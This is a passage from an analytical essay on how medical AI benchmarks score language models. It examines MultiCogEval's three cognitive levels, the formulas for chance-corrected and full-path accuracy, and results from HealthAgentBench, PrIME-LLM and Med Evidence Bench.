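Some benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring on purpose. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study first posted in June, contains 75 tasks in which agents work on raw clinical data. An agent might search a database of patient records, compare a series of chest X-rays to correct a faulty report, or write code to inspect a CT scan slice by slice. Guessing would answer a single yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so the benchmark combines several questions into one task and requires every answer to be right. With five questions, the chance of passing by luck drops to 3%, but an agent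 that is 90% accurate on each question would still fail 41% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of six agents, passed 43 of 75 tasks (57.3%). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 38, and the weakest agent passed 24. Each agent had one scored attempt per task. With so few tasks, the margin of error on the top score is about 11 percentage points either way, so Opus 5.5's lead of five tasks could be luck.

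The results by category are more useful than the total. Agents did comparatively well at picking out tumour areas on microscope slides and at building models that predict events from patient records. They did badly at interpreting CT and MRI scans precisely and at finding every error planted in a database. An agent that overlooks something on a CT scan may have planned its work sensibly but misread the image. Longer tasks did not always lower performance either. When Opus 5.5 could hand parts of the work to subordinate agents, its performance did not drop as Liu and colleagues combined more parts into a task.

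Only three of the nine categories concern diagnosis, and in those three the agent neither questions a patient nor decides which tests to order. A 57% score on HealthAgentBench is therefore not comparable with 83% on SDBench, even though both come from agents that work through many steps.

### Case specificity

Another problem with long cases is that performance varies from one case to the next, as van der Vleuten and colleagues found in human candidates. Medical educators call this case specificity. The usual explanation is that clinical skill depends heavily on knowledge of the particular problem, so a doctor who is good with chest pain may not be good with rashes.

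The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, shows how many cases an examiner needs. If candidates' scores on any two cases have a correlation of *r*, the total score over *k* cases has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Reliability here means the expected correlation between this total and the total on a new set of *k* cases. Suppose that *r* is 0.2, a weak correlation. One case then has a reliability of 0.2, and 12 cases have a reliability of 0.75. Reaching 0.8, a common target for important examinations, takes 16 cases. If *r* is 0.1, it takes 36. At 20 minutes a case, a student would need more than five hours to complete 16 cases and 12 hours to complete 36.

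The correlations between cases may be different for models, but Hager and colleagues' results show signs of the same problem. When OASST had to gather information itself, it diagnosed 82% of the patients with appendicitis and 44% of those with pancreatitis. When given all the information, Meditron matched or beat the other models on three of the four diseases but failed on cholecystitis, because it usually answered "gallstones" and left out the inflammation. It would have ranked near the top on a test of only appendicitis cases and near the bottom on a test of only cholecystitis cases.

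Using many cases is less of an obstacle with models than with students, because models do not get tired. But the cases also have to be varied. Hager and colleagues' 2,400 patients show precisely how a model handles four causes of abdominal pain, but very little about how it would handle a stroke. SDBench's 304 journal cases are a broader sample, but editors selected them for being unusual.

### Closer to practice

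Supporters of simulations can reply that real medicine is complex too, and that a test without that complexity no longer tests the job. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, said in the report carried by The Express Tribune, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Hager and colleagues' results support him, because anyone who had seen only the scores with all the information supplied would have overestimated how well those models could work up a patient alone.

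Whole-case simulations are closer to practice than exam questions are, but they still fall some way short of it. A gatekeeper answers from a written record, and the agent's decisions don't affect a real patient. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of medical agents, classes sequential diagnosis of this kind as a controlled benchmark rather than live care, and warns that simulated environments can't replace studies in hospitals. Microsoft is planning a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, but Microsoft has not given a start date.

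### Scoring each stage

A better answer to the five-step problem is to score the steps separately. Hager and colleagues did this for treatment. Of the 957 patients with appendicitis, 808 had their appendix removed. Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed 603 of those 808, and it recommended the operation for 97.5% of the 603. Leaving out the patients it misdiagnosed kept one mistake from counting twice. But the 603 were probably the more obvious cases, so the treatment score may be too high.

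Another method is to change one part of the task at a time. When Hager and colleagues' models had to gather their own information, they also had to work over many turns and follow rules for making requests, and any of this could have lowered their scores. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of patient records, separates these influences with three conditions. In the first, an ordinary language model receives the relevant records. In the second, an agent receives the same records but works in a loop. In the third, the agent has to retrieve the records itself. Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of working as an agent, and comparing the last two measures the effect of having to retrieve the records.

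Medical schools already score performance in parts using OSCE stations. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts 44 simulated-patient cases from study material for Step 2 Clinical Skills, a former part of the American licensing exam. In one case, a 46-year-old man has chest pain. The model being tested has to ask him useful questions, choose physical examinations and justify them, explain its findings to him, and list possible diagnoses with supporting evidence. A second language model plays the examiner and marks each of these four sections by different rules. For example, a question to the patient earns a point if it matches one on the examiner's list and has not already been asked.

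Yao and colleagues divided the cases into 1,667 separate items, each with its own input, so a poor question early in a case need not affect the later sections. This makes the scores easier to interpret but removes some of the dependence between steps that distinguishes a whole case from a series of short questions. They defend the small number of cases by pointing out that students passed or failed the human exam on only twelve.

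PrIME-LLM also scores a case in stages. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published it in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. They gave 21 language models 29 standard cases, a part at a time, and medical students marked the answers at each stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The hospital group Mass General Brigham, where the researchers work, reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. The models did much worse at the start of a case, when they had to list the diseases that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis). 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, reports that every model failed on more than 80% of these questions.

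Rao and colleagues then combined the stages into one number again. They plotted a model's accuracy in five domains as the corners of a pentagon and used the area of the shape as its score (HealthDay, 2026). The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78. This score is harder to interpret and less informative than the five separate accuracies. If they divided by the area of a pentagon with perfect accuracy in every domain, a model with 80% accuracy in each would score 0.64, because area shrinks with the square of the sides. The score also depends on the order of the corners. A model with 50% in two domains and 100% in the other three would score 0.65 if the weak domains were next to each other and 0.60 if they were not.

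Even the score for a single stage depends on what counts as a correct answer. In a study published in *Science* the same month, Brodeur and colleagues tested an OpenAI reasoning model on 76 emergency cases from Beth Israel. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), they graded its diagnoses at three points from triage, the first quick assessment on arrival, to hospital admission. At triage, when the least information is available, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

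This looks like the opposite of Rao and colleagues' finding that models are weak at the beginning of a case. Much of the difference probably comes from the marking. Rao and colleagues counted every answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so a list that left out one possible disease could fail even if it included the one the patient had. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for close answers. They also had physicians attempt the same cases, and a low score is weaker evidence that a model is poor if doctors would score lower.

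Cancer treatment is well suited to stage scoring because written guidelines set out the sequence of decisions. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made 1,586 questions from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, and 419 more from published reports of colorectal cancer. Each guideline question covers one decision, and in some the right decision is to ask for more information. For example, if a patient's colorectal cancer has spread and nobody has tested the tumour for certain mutations, the model should request the test before recommending a drug whose use depends on the result.

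Nine leading models all got the same 42.1% of the questions wrong. The share was 35.7% for the guideline questions and 66.4% for the case reports. The case-report figure is less alarming than it looks, because the answer marked correct was whatever treatment the patient's doctors had given, and journals tend to publish cases in which doctors tried something unusual. Some of the answers marked correct for the guideline questions may also be wrong. A largely automated process produced the questions, and in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, many of the exam questions that every model got wrong seemed to have doubtful answer keys.

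Zhang and colleagues' labels for wrong answers are more useful than the total score. Their scoring program distinguishes 14 kinds of failure, including going ahead with treatment when the model should have asked for more information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, without scoring higher overall. Zhang and colleagues also found that on 3% to 9% of the questions, models described the right next step in their reasoning but gave a different final answer, an error that more medical knowledge would not have prevented.

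## How can the same medical knowledge be tested at three levels?

Exam-style questions and whole-case simulations usually cover different diseases, so a model's scores on the two are hard to compare. A model that does well on MedQA but badly on Hager and colleagues' abdominal cases may be poor at gathering information, or it may just have learned less about abdominal disease. Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark, MultiCogEval, to remove this doubt by testing the same medical knowledge at three levels. They also wanted to fill the gap between question sets they considered too simple and simulations they considered too complex.

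Zhou and colleagues test medical knowledge at three levels that follow a doctor's training. Students learn basic medicine from lectures and textbooks, interns apply it to simple cases, and residents diagnose and treat patients under supervision. The levels are preliminary knowledge grasp, comprehensive knowledge application and scenario-based problem solving, which correspond roughly to recall, application and multi-step decision-making.

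Zhou and colleagues propose three principles for any benchmark of this kind, in medicine or elsewhere:

- **Task relevance:** the tasks at each level should require the kind of thinking that defines the level.
- **Knowledge consistency:** every level should cover the same knowledge. Otherwise a lower score at a higher level could mean only that the topics were less familiar.
- **Metric alignment:** scores should be comparable across levels. Guessing gets half of a set of true-or-false questions right, but only a fifth of a set with five options.

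### One question in four versions

For the lowest level, Zhou and colleagues used 795 unchanged questions from MedQA and 2,816 from MedMCQA. Their MedQA questions have five options, while those in Jin and colleagues' version have four.

One of these questions describes a 25-year-old man with pain in his left shoulder that has steadily worsened over three years. He reports no injury, fever or morning stiffness. The model must choose which of five enzymes he most likely lacks, and the answer is homogentisic acid oxidase. People without this enzyme have alkaptonuria, a rare inherited disease in which homogentisic acid builds up, damages the joints and blackens urine that is left standing.

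For the middle level, Zhou and colleagues kept the description of the patient and rewrote the question in three ways.

| Version | Task | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | Choose the missing enzyme from five options | Homogentisic acid oxidase |
| Statement validation | Judge the statement that homogentisic acid oxidase is most likely deficient in this patient | Correct |
| Multi-step rectification | Check the answer of "Alice", who chose phenylalanine hydroxylase, and correct it if necessary | Incorrect; the answer is homogentisic acid oxidase |
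| Answer existence judgment | Decide whether the right answer is among five options, after tyrosine aminotransferase has replaced homogentisic acid oxidase | No |

Statement validation removes the answer options and asks whether a single statement is true or false. Zhou and colleagues argue that a list of options contains clues, so a true-or-false question is not necessarily easier than a choice of five. A model can pick the most plausible option without fully understanding why it is right, and doctors do not usually have a list to choose from.

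Multi-step rectification is meant to imitate decisions that depend on earlier ones, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease and then prescribes a treatment for it. The model has to judge Alice's answer before it can decide whether to replace it.

Answer existence judgment is included because real decisions are much more open than a choice of five, and a doctor may have to consider hundreds of diseases. When the right answer may be missing, a model can't simply pick the best option. The prompt states that there is a 50% chance that the answer is missing.

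Each rewritten version comes as a pair. The model judges one true statement and one false one, checks Alice once when she is right and once when she is wrong, and sees the list of options once with the correct answer and once without it. Each exam question so produces six new ones, for a total of 21,666.

GPT-4o wrote the statements and the replacement options. Three doctors checked a batch of 100 and found that about 95% were correct. With a batch that small, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. A single error can reverse the right answer to a question, for example if the replacement option also fits the patient.

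Some of the same researchers had already used similar tasks in *MultifacetEval* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which turned 800 MedQA questions into true-or-false questions and "revision" questions like the one about Alice. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose the right symptom from a list, then judged a statement naming the same symptom to be false. The researchers described the tasks as testing different facets of knowing a fact, and counted a fact as mastered only if the model answered every version correctly.

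MultiCogEval uses nearly the same tasks to represent a higher cognitive level. The earlier study contains a hint of this idea. Its smaller models did little better than guessing on the true-or-false and revision questions, and the researchers suggested that these questions might require higher-level abilities. But a low score could also mean that the models knew the facts less securely, as the researchers had concluded.

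### Correcting for guessing

To make scores comparable, Zhou and colleagues rescale them so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The result is called chance-corrected accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (raw accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

GPT-4o, for example, answered about 82.7% of the MedQA questions correctly. Guessing among five options gets 20% right, so its corrected accuracy is

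(0.8266 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.783, or 78.3%.

On true-or-false questions, where guessing gets 50% right, the same raw accuracy would become only 65.3%. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score, as a few of the smallest models did on answer existence judgment. The correction accounts for blind guessing but does not remove the advantage of partial knowledge.

Multi-step rectification needs more care because the chance score depends on how a model guesses. A model that knows no medicine and always agrees with Alice would score 100% on the half where she is right and 0% on the half where she is wrong, or 50% overall if the halves count equally. *MultifacetEval* reports that some models did well on its revision questions in this way. Another model that knows no medicine might always disagree and pick one of the other four options at random. It would score 0% on the first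 half and 25% on the second, or 12.5% overall. The two models should get the same score, since neither knows any medicine.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by weighting the two halves differently. Let *N* be the number of options, and let *a* be the weight on the questions where Alice is right, which leaves 1 − *a* for the questions where she is wrong. A guessing model agrees with her with probability *p*. When she is right, the model is correct with probability *p*. When she is wrong, the model must disagree, with probability 1 − *p*, and then find the answer among the remaining *N* − 1 options. Its expected score is

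*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*) / (*N* − 1).

The score should not depend on *p*. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the first term gains *a* and the second loses (1 − *a*) / (*N* − 1), so these two amounts must be equal:

*a* = (1 − *a*) / (*N* − 1).

Multiplying both sides by *N* − 1 gives *aN* − *a* = 1 − *a*, so *a* = 1/*N*.

The other half therefore has a weight of 1 − 1/*N*. With five options, the weights are 20% and 80%. The model that always agrees scores 20% × 1 = 20%, and the model that always disagrees scores 80% × 1/4 = 20%, so the chance score is the same as on the original question. The weights also match how often Alice would be right and wrong if she picked her answers at random.

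The task has a weakness. Suppose that a model answers the original question without considering Alice's answer, then compares the two. It will respond correctly whenever its own answer is right and fail whenever its own answer is wrong, whether or not Alice was right. Its score will therefore equal its score on the original question, even though the task is supposed to need an extra step. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the study, did score within about a point of its original average on this task. A model that scores much lower may be deferring to Alice, which would be a fault in a medical assistant but is not a failure to apply medical knowledge.

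### From exam questions to hospital records

For the highest level, Zhou and colleagues needed patients whose diseases also appeared in the exam questions. They used the program MedCAT to find disease names in the questions, then searched MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that Hager and colleagues had used, for patients admitted with those diseases. The disease had to be the first diagnosis listed at discharge, and they excluded records that listed several of these diseases. They dropped any disease with ten or fewer admissions and randomly selected 100 admissions for any disease with more than 100. This left 2,176 records covering 42 diseases, compared with four in Hager and colleagues' simulation.

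The model first reads the history of the patient's illness. It can then request a physical examination, laboratory tests, microbiology tests (such as a blood culture) or scans, or it can give its diagnosis. It receives the physical examination findings immediately, but it has to name the specific tests or scans it is requesting. A program matches these names with the tests in the record, allowing for synonyms, and returns the results. If a request is invalid, the model gets an error message and another try.

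After each result, the model chooses from the remaining actions, so it appears to get only one round of each kind of test. It can use a blood result to choose a scan, but it cannot order more blood tests because of what the scan showed. The task involves several dependent decisions, though fewer than a doctor would have to make.

When the model is ready, it names the disease without a list of options. Zhou and colleagues score the result with full-path accuracy, which gives credit for a correct diagnosis only in proportion to the recorded examinations that the model ordered. For *n* patients, the basic formula is

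full-path accuracy = (1/*n*) × the sum over all patients of (*D* × *E*),

where *D* is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *E* is the number of recorded examinations the model ordered divided by the total number in the record.

They also average *E* across the kinds of examination, so that a long list of blood tests does not dominate the score. Suppose a record contains a physical examination, 20 blood tests, one culture and two scans. The model requests the physical examination, six of the blood tests and one scan. It has covered 100%, 30%, 0% and 50% of the four kinds, so *E* is 0.45. The model scores 0.45 for that patient if it then names the right disease, and zero if it names the wrong one. They also give each disease equal weight and set the chance score at zero, because a model is unlikely to guess a disease without answer options.

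### Does rewriting a question raise its level?

Some middle-level questions still test recall. In their instructions to GPT-4o, Zhou and colleagues include a question that asks for the gene for the mineralization of dentin, the hard tissue under tooth enamel. They turn it into the statement "MAP1B is the gene for Dentin mineralization," which is false according to the answer key, which gives PHEX. There is no patient to consider and nothing else to work out, so a model only has to remember the gene.

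In the revised Bloom's taxonomy, this is recognising, which belongs to the lowest category, Remember. *The Cognitive Process Dimension*, a University of South Carolina summary of the taxonomy, lists true-or-false and multiple-choice questions as ways to test it.

Such questions probably make up much of the middle level. MedMCQA supplies 16,896 of the 21,666 rewritten questions, and Thapa and colleagues' classifier marked more than 90% of MedMCQA questions as depending on knowledge rather than reasoning. Zhou and colleagues report MedQA and MedMCQA separately, so readers can at least look at the MedQA results alone.

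True-or-false questions can also test application, which requires a model to use a fact as well as remember it. *MediEval* (2025) puts statements in the context of real patients' records, and the model has to judge whether each statement is medically true and whether the record supports it. For example, a model may correctly state that patients with severe kidney disease should not take the diabetes drug metformin, but miss the problem when a patient's kidney disease is hard to find in a long, untidy record.

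The statement about the man with shoulder pain is also application, but by the National Board's definition so was the original question, because it describes a patient without naming his disease. *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning* (Mayer, 2002), which explains the revised taxonomy, classifies a similar task, identifying a mental disorder from a patient's behaviour, under Understand, one category above Remember.

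Rewriting therefore leaves both questions at their original levels. The shoulder question tests application in every version, and the dentin question tests recall. Zhou and colleagues describe the unchanged exam questions as simple recall tasks, which does not fit a question that requires a diagnosis, even though their lowest level includes some initial understanding as well as memory.

Multi-step rectification looks more like a higher-level task, because Mayer puts judging a proposed solution under Evaluate, the second-highest category. The task would belong there if a model had to explain what was wrong with Alice's reasoning. But Alice gives no reasoning, and a model can do the task by answering the original question.

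Answer existence judgment has another problem, because Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o to write a misleading option "to increase the difficulty of the question." A lower score could therefore come from a harder wrong option, even if the kind of thinking hasn't changed. For example, to reject tyrosine aminotransferase, a model needs a fact about a sixth enzyme that the original question did not mention.

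The task also suits some exam questions poorly. Many ask for the best of the listed options, so removing the intended answer can make another option the best. Suppose a question asks which scan to order for a man with suspected appendicitis, and the intended answer is CT. Without CT on the list, ultrasound may be the best choice, but it will still be scored as wrong. The shoulder question does not have this problem, because only one enzyme deficiency causes alkaptonuria.

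### Changing what the model is given

A different way to separate the levels is to change how much of the work the examiner has already done. Alkaptonuria could supply all three levels:

- **Recall:** the model reads the name of the disease and chooses the missing enzyme from five options.
- **Application:** the model reads a full description of the patient, without the name of the disease, and chooses from the same five enzymes.
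- **Multi-step decision-making:** the model learns only that a young man's shoulder hurts. It has to ask about his urine, examine him and order a test for homogentisic acid before it chooses from the same list.

The key fact, the correct answer and the options would stay the same. The disadvantage is that someone with medical training would have to write three versions of every question and work out the results of any test the model might order, whereas Zhou and colleagues could produce thousands of questions with GPT-4o and a few templates.

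Sorting existing questions would be easier than writing new ones. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) counts MedQA questions from Step 1 of the licensing exam as tests of knowledge, and those from Steps 2 and 3 as tests of clinical reasoning. It also divides MedMCQA into "didactic" and "clinical" questions. This approach avoids treating every unchanged exam question as a test of recall, but the two groups cover different topics, so they don't test the same knowledge at different levels.

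*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying the information the model is given. Its benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 items that physicians wrote from Chinese-language materials. At the lowest level, 319 multiple-choice questions test whether a model remembers what a guideline recommends. Another 852 items describe a clinical situation, state the question and supply the information needed to answer it. The last 365 contain a patient's complete laboratory report with little other context, and the model has to notice the medical problem itself.

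Zhao and colleagues call the middle task evidence application, meaning the correct use of a medical rule when the question is explicit. They call the top task evidence activation, because the model must first recognise that a rule is relevant. In one item, the report belongs to a patient with fatty liver disease, and the marking scheme covers the risk of liver scarring. A doctor skimming routine results has to spot this kind of problem without a prompt.

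This is a clearer distinction than the one between choosing an enzyme and judging a statement about the same enzyme. But the top level is not multi-step decision-making in the full sense, because the laboratory has already done the tests and the model doesn't have to order them. The levels also differ in format, with multiple-choice questions at the lowest level and open answers at the others, and the prompts at the top level are about seven times as long as those in the middle. Zhao and colleagues warn that the differences in score between levels therefore can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

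### The same diseases, but different knowledge

MultiCogEval keeps the medical knowledge it tests largely consistent across its two lower levels, because the middle level reuses the exam questions from the lowest. Apart from the replacement options, the middle level requires few new facts.

The match with the hospital records is much looser, because Zhou and colleagues matched only disease names. A model could correctly answer an exam question about which drug can cause pancreatitis and still fail to identify the enzyme to measure in a patient with abdominal pain. Even a passing mention may be enough to put a disease in the pool. For example, a program that looks for disease names could pick up diabetes from the MedQA question about chlamydia, although that question doesn't test knowledge of diabetes.

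The lower levels also cover material beyond the 42 diseases, and MedMCQA includes some subjects with no direct link to a diagnosis. Rare diseases such as alkaptonuria are unlikely to appear at the top level, because few of them would account for more than ten admissions to the one Boston hospital that supplied the records.

A simple improvement would be to compare the hospital cases only with exam questions about the same 42 diseases. This would mean regrouping the existing answers, with no new tests. The knowledge tested would still not be identical, because the hospital cases also require a model to interpret laboratory values, which an exam question about appendicitis may never test.

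It may not be possible to test exactly the same knowledge at all three levels. Multi-step decision-making, the top level, includes knowing which tests to order, so a benchmark that removed this extra knowledge would no longer test that level. The best a designer can do is test the extra knowledge separately, for instance with a short exam question about which blood test to order for suspected pancreatitis.

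### Recorded and necessary examinations

Full-path accuracy treats every examination in a patient's record as one the model should have ordered. But hospitals run tests for many reasons besides finding the main disease, such as checking that a patient is fit for surgery and monitoring drug effects or older illnesses.

A physical examination, a white-cell count, a pregnancy test and a scan might be enough to diagnose the 24-year-old woman with appendicitis, for example. If her record also includes clotting tests before the operation and a blood sugar measurement, a model that leaves these out will lose credit. If the hospital forgot the pregnancy test, a model that ordered one would get no credit for it.

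The formula also doesn't account for excessive testing, unlike the scoring of the licensing exam's simulations and SDBench. A model that requests as many tests as it can may get full credit for its examinations, and it can score higher than a model that follows the prompt's instruction to order only necessary tests.

Zhou and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that missing a critical examination can do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary one. This is a good reason to give extra weight to critical examinations, but a weaker reason to count every recorded test, because the formula treats a forgotten routine blood test much like a forgotten test for a dangerous disease.

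The choice greatly affects the results. DeepSeek-V3 named the right disease for 53.6% of patients, but its full-path accuracy was only 19.4%. The lost credit must partly reflect poor investigation and may partly reflect sensible restraint, but the formula cannot separate the two.

It also undermines the third principle, metric alignment. At the lower levels, a model gets 100% by answering every question correctly, but at the top level, a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly after ordering 40% of the recorded examinations would score 40%. Models also see five worked examples before each question at the lower levels and none before the hospital cases.

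Doctors could fix much of this by writing a short list of essential examinations for each of the 42 diseases, based on clinical guidelines like those that Hager and colleagues used. Writing 42 lists would be far less work than reviewing 2,176 records, though doctors would have to allow for patients who need unusual examinations. Without such lists, the percentage of correct final diagnoses is the better figure to compare with the exam scores, even though it gives full credit to a model that guessed the disease without examining the patient.

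## How far do scores fall as the level rises?

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 general-purpose language models and eight medical ones on MultiCogEval. Almost every model scored lower at the middle level than at the lowest, and lower again at the highest. The table lists the best model from each of six families, excluding two reasoning models. It shows chance-corrected accuracy for the lowest and middle levels, averaged over MedQA and MedMCQA, and full-path accuracy for the highest.

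| Model | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 49.3% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 42.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.8% | 45.0% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.3% | 39.0% | 17.8% |
| Phi-4 | 54.4% | 36.4% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.1% | 31.9% | 11.2% |

GPT-4o's score fell 22 points from the lowest level to the middle one, and another 30 from the middle to the highest. DeepSeek-V3's fell 30 points and then 23. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current models do well on basic medical knowledge but have difficulty using it to solve realistic problems.

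"Current" here means models released between early 2023 and January 2025. The newest models in the study were already much better at the middle level, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 66%. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on only about a tenth of the items, so a difference of a few points between those two means little. The falls from level to level are too large to be due to chance, but much of their size depends on one unusual task at the middle level and on the scoring formula at the highest.

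### One task causes most of the first fall

The middle-level score is the average of three tasks, and models did very differently on them.

| Model | Original question | Multi-step rectification | Statement validation | Answer existence judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 66.3% | 58.8% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 67.4% | 53.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.8% | 61.0% | 50.2% | 23.8% |
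| Llama 3 70B | 62.3% | 60.0% | 47.2% | 9.9% |
| Phi-4 | 54.4% | 51.6% | 40.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.1% | 46.7% | 38.5% | 10.4% |

These six models lost only 2 to 5 points on multi-step rectification, in which the model checks Alice's answer. Strong models may have largely ignored Alice and answered the original question. Some small models did far worse. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fell from 38% on the original questions to 8% when it had to judge Alice's answer.

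The six models' scores fell by 12 to 18 points on statement validation and by 37 to 66 points on answer existence judgment, in which the model decides whether the right answer is on the list. DeepSeek-V3 scored 6.3% on answer existence judgment, which is equivalent to getting 53% of the yes-or-no questions right, barely better than chance. GPT-4o got about 61% right.

Without the answer existence judgment task, GPT-4o's middle-level score would be 62.6%. Its fall from the low level to the middle level would shrink from 22 points to about 9, and DeepSeek-V3's from 30 points to about 12. Zhou and colleagues would object to leaving the task out, because they see its low scores as evidence that models can't cope with the wide range of possible answers in real medicine. But a fall that comes mostly from one of three tasks is weak evidence about how well models apply medical knowledge in general,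 whatever makes that task so hard.

GPT-4o also lost about as much on MedMCQA (22 points) as on MedQA (21). Most MedMCQA questions test recall both before and after rewriting, while most MedQA questions describe a patient in both versions. If a move from recall to application caused the fall, it would be odd for the two drops to be so similar.

### The scoring formula causes the second fall

At the highest level, DeepSeek-V3 named the right disease for 53.6% of patients but ordered an average of only 30.0% of the examinations in their records. Multiplying the two averages gives 16%. The model's full-path accuracy was a little higher, at 19.4%, probably because it ordered more of the recorded examinations for the patients it diagnosed correctly.

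DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 53 points from the lowest level to the highest, and 34 of those points come from multiplying by the share of examinations. The same multiplication accounts for 30 points of GPT-4o's 52-point fall.

The second fall, which comes when models have to work up a patient themselves, mostly disappears if only diagnosis is counted. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 49.2% of the patients, almost the same as its middle-level score of 49.3%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 11 points higher on diagnosis than at the middle level. Of the six models in the table, only Qwen2.5-72B did clearly worse on diagnosis, with 39.6% against 45.0%. The two percentages measure different things, so similar scores don't mean that the hospital cases and the rewritten questions are equally hard.

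Zhou and colleagues say the scores are low because models don't consider all the possibilities and don't request the information they need. Their results give only limited support to this explanation. Llama 3 70B ordered 38.8% of the recorded examinations, more than any other model in the table, but correctly diagnosed only 38.1% of the patients, while DeepSeek-V3 correctly diagnosed over half. The two models are within two points of each other on full-path accuracy, so a hospital choosing between them would also want to know their diagnosis rates.

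Two medical models, Meditron-70B and MMed-Llama3-8B, had the lowest scores, 0.3% each at the highest level, because they repeated the instructions or wrote irrelevant text. For the Llama and Qwen models, accuracy varied widely between the 42 diseases, so a different selection could have changed their scores noticeably.

### Four clinicians try the benchmark

To check that the upper levels are harder, Zhou and colleagues gave 100 items to four licensed clinicians with three to eight years of experience. The sample contained 20 original MedQA questions, 20 of each of the three rewritten versions, and 20 hospital cases. The clinicians scored 68.8% at the lowest level, 54.2% at the middle and 23.5% at the highest. They also rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose from 5.0 to 6.0 to 7.5 across the levels. The median rating rose only from 5.5 to 5.8 between the lower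 two levels.

The models' scores are corrected for guessing, but the clinicians' scores don't seem to be. If all four clinicians answered every question, 68.8% is 55 correct answers out of 80, and 54.2% is 130 out of 240. Guessing raises uncorrected scores much more at the middle level than at the lowest.

Guessing gets 20% of the original questions right, so correcting for guessing lowers the clinicians' score at the lowest level to 61%. At the middle level, guessing gets half of the answers right on two of the tasks, and between 12.5% and 50% on the questions about Alice if she is right half the time. Guessing therefore scores between 37.5% and 50% overall at this level, and the correction lowers the clinicians' score from 54.2% to between 8% and 27%.

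The clinicians' scores thus fell by at least 34 points between the lowest and middle levels, compared with 21 for GPT-4o on the same kind of question. Licensed doctors who can answer exam questions reasonably well should be able to apply the same knowledge at a level meant to match the work of an intern, so the rewritten questions are probably confusing, or some of them have doubtful answers. The lowest level also had only 20 questions, so a few unusually easy ones could have raised that score considerably.

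The 23.5% at the highest level is harder to interpret. Four clinicians and 20 cases make 80 diagnoses, but no whole number of correct diagnoses gives 23.5%, since 18 would be 22.5% and 19 would be 23.8%. The figure may be full-path accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues do not state which rule they used. They told the clinicians to give a diagnosis once the results were sufficient, and under the full-path rule anyone who did so would lose credit for every recorded test they had not ordered. The clinicians may therefore have found the right disease much more often than 23.5% of the time.

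### Newer models on guidelines, scenarios and laboratory reports

Zhao and colleagues tested ten much newer systems, nearly all released in 2026, on Med Evidence Bench. Eight are general-purpose models, and two, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, are made for medicine. The benchmark's three levels are guideline questions, written scenarios and patients' laboratory reports.

For the scenarios and reports, physicians broke the ideal answer into points, weighted by clinical importance. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, but any answer with a safety-critical error, such as altering a patient's test result, earns nothing. For the guideline questions, the score is the percentage answered correctly.

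All ten systems answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 guideline questions correctly (97.5% to 99.7%). Their scores on the other two levels were much lower.

| System | Written scenarios | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 65.8% | 37.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 45.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 44.8% | 21.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 44.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April preview) | 37.8% | 22.6% |
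| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| OpenEvidence | 36.3% | 44.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32.2% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August release) | 31.8% | 25.3% |
| Spark X2 | 29.2% | 18.2% |

The average score was about 40% on the scenarios and 29% on the laboratory reports. Most of the fall came between the guideline questions and the scenarios, where the average dropped by almost 60 points. It dropped only 11 more points on the laboratory reports, where GLM-5.3 scored about the same as on the scenarios and OpenEvidence scored 8 points higher. Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website rather than under the conditions they set for the other systems, so its result is less comparable.

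A multiple-choice question gives full marks for one correct choice, while the physicians' marking schemes average nearly four criteria for a scenario and eight for a laboratory report, including safety criteria. An answer can therefore reach the right conclusion and still miss half the points, so a score of 40% does not mean that a model was wrong about 60% of the patients.

#### Where models lost points on the laboratory reports

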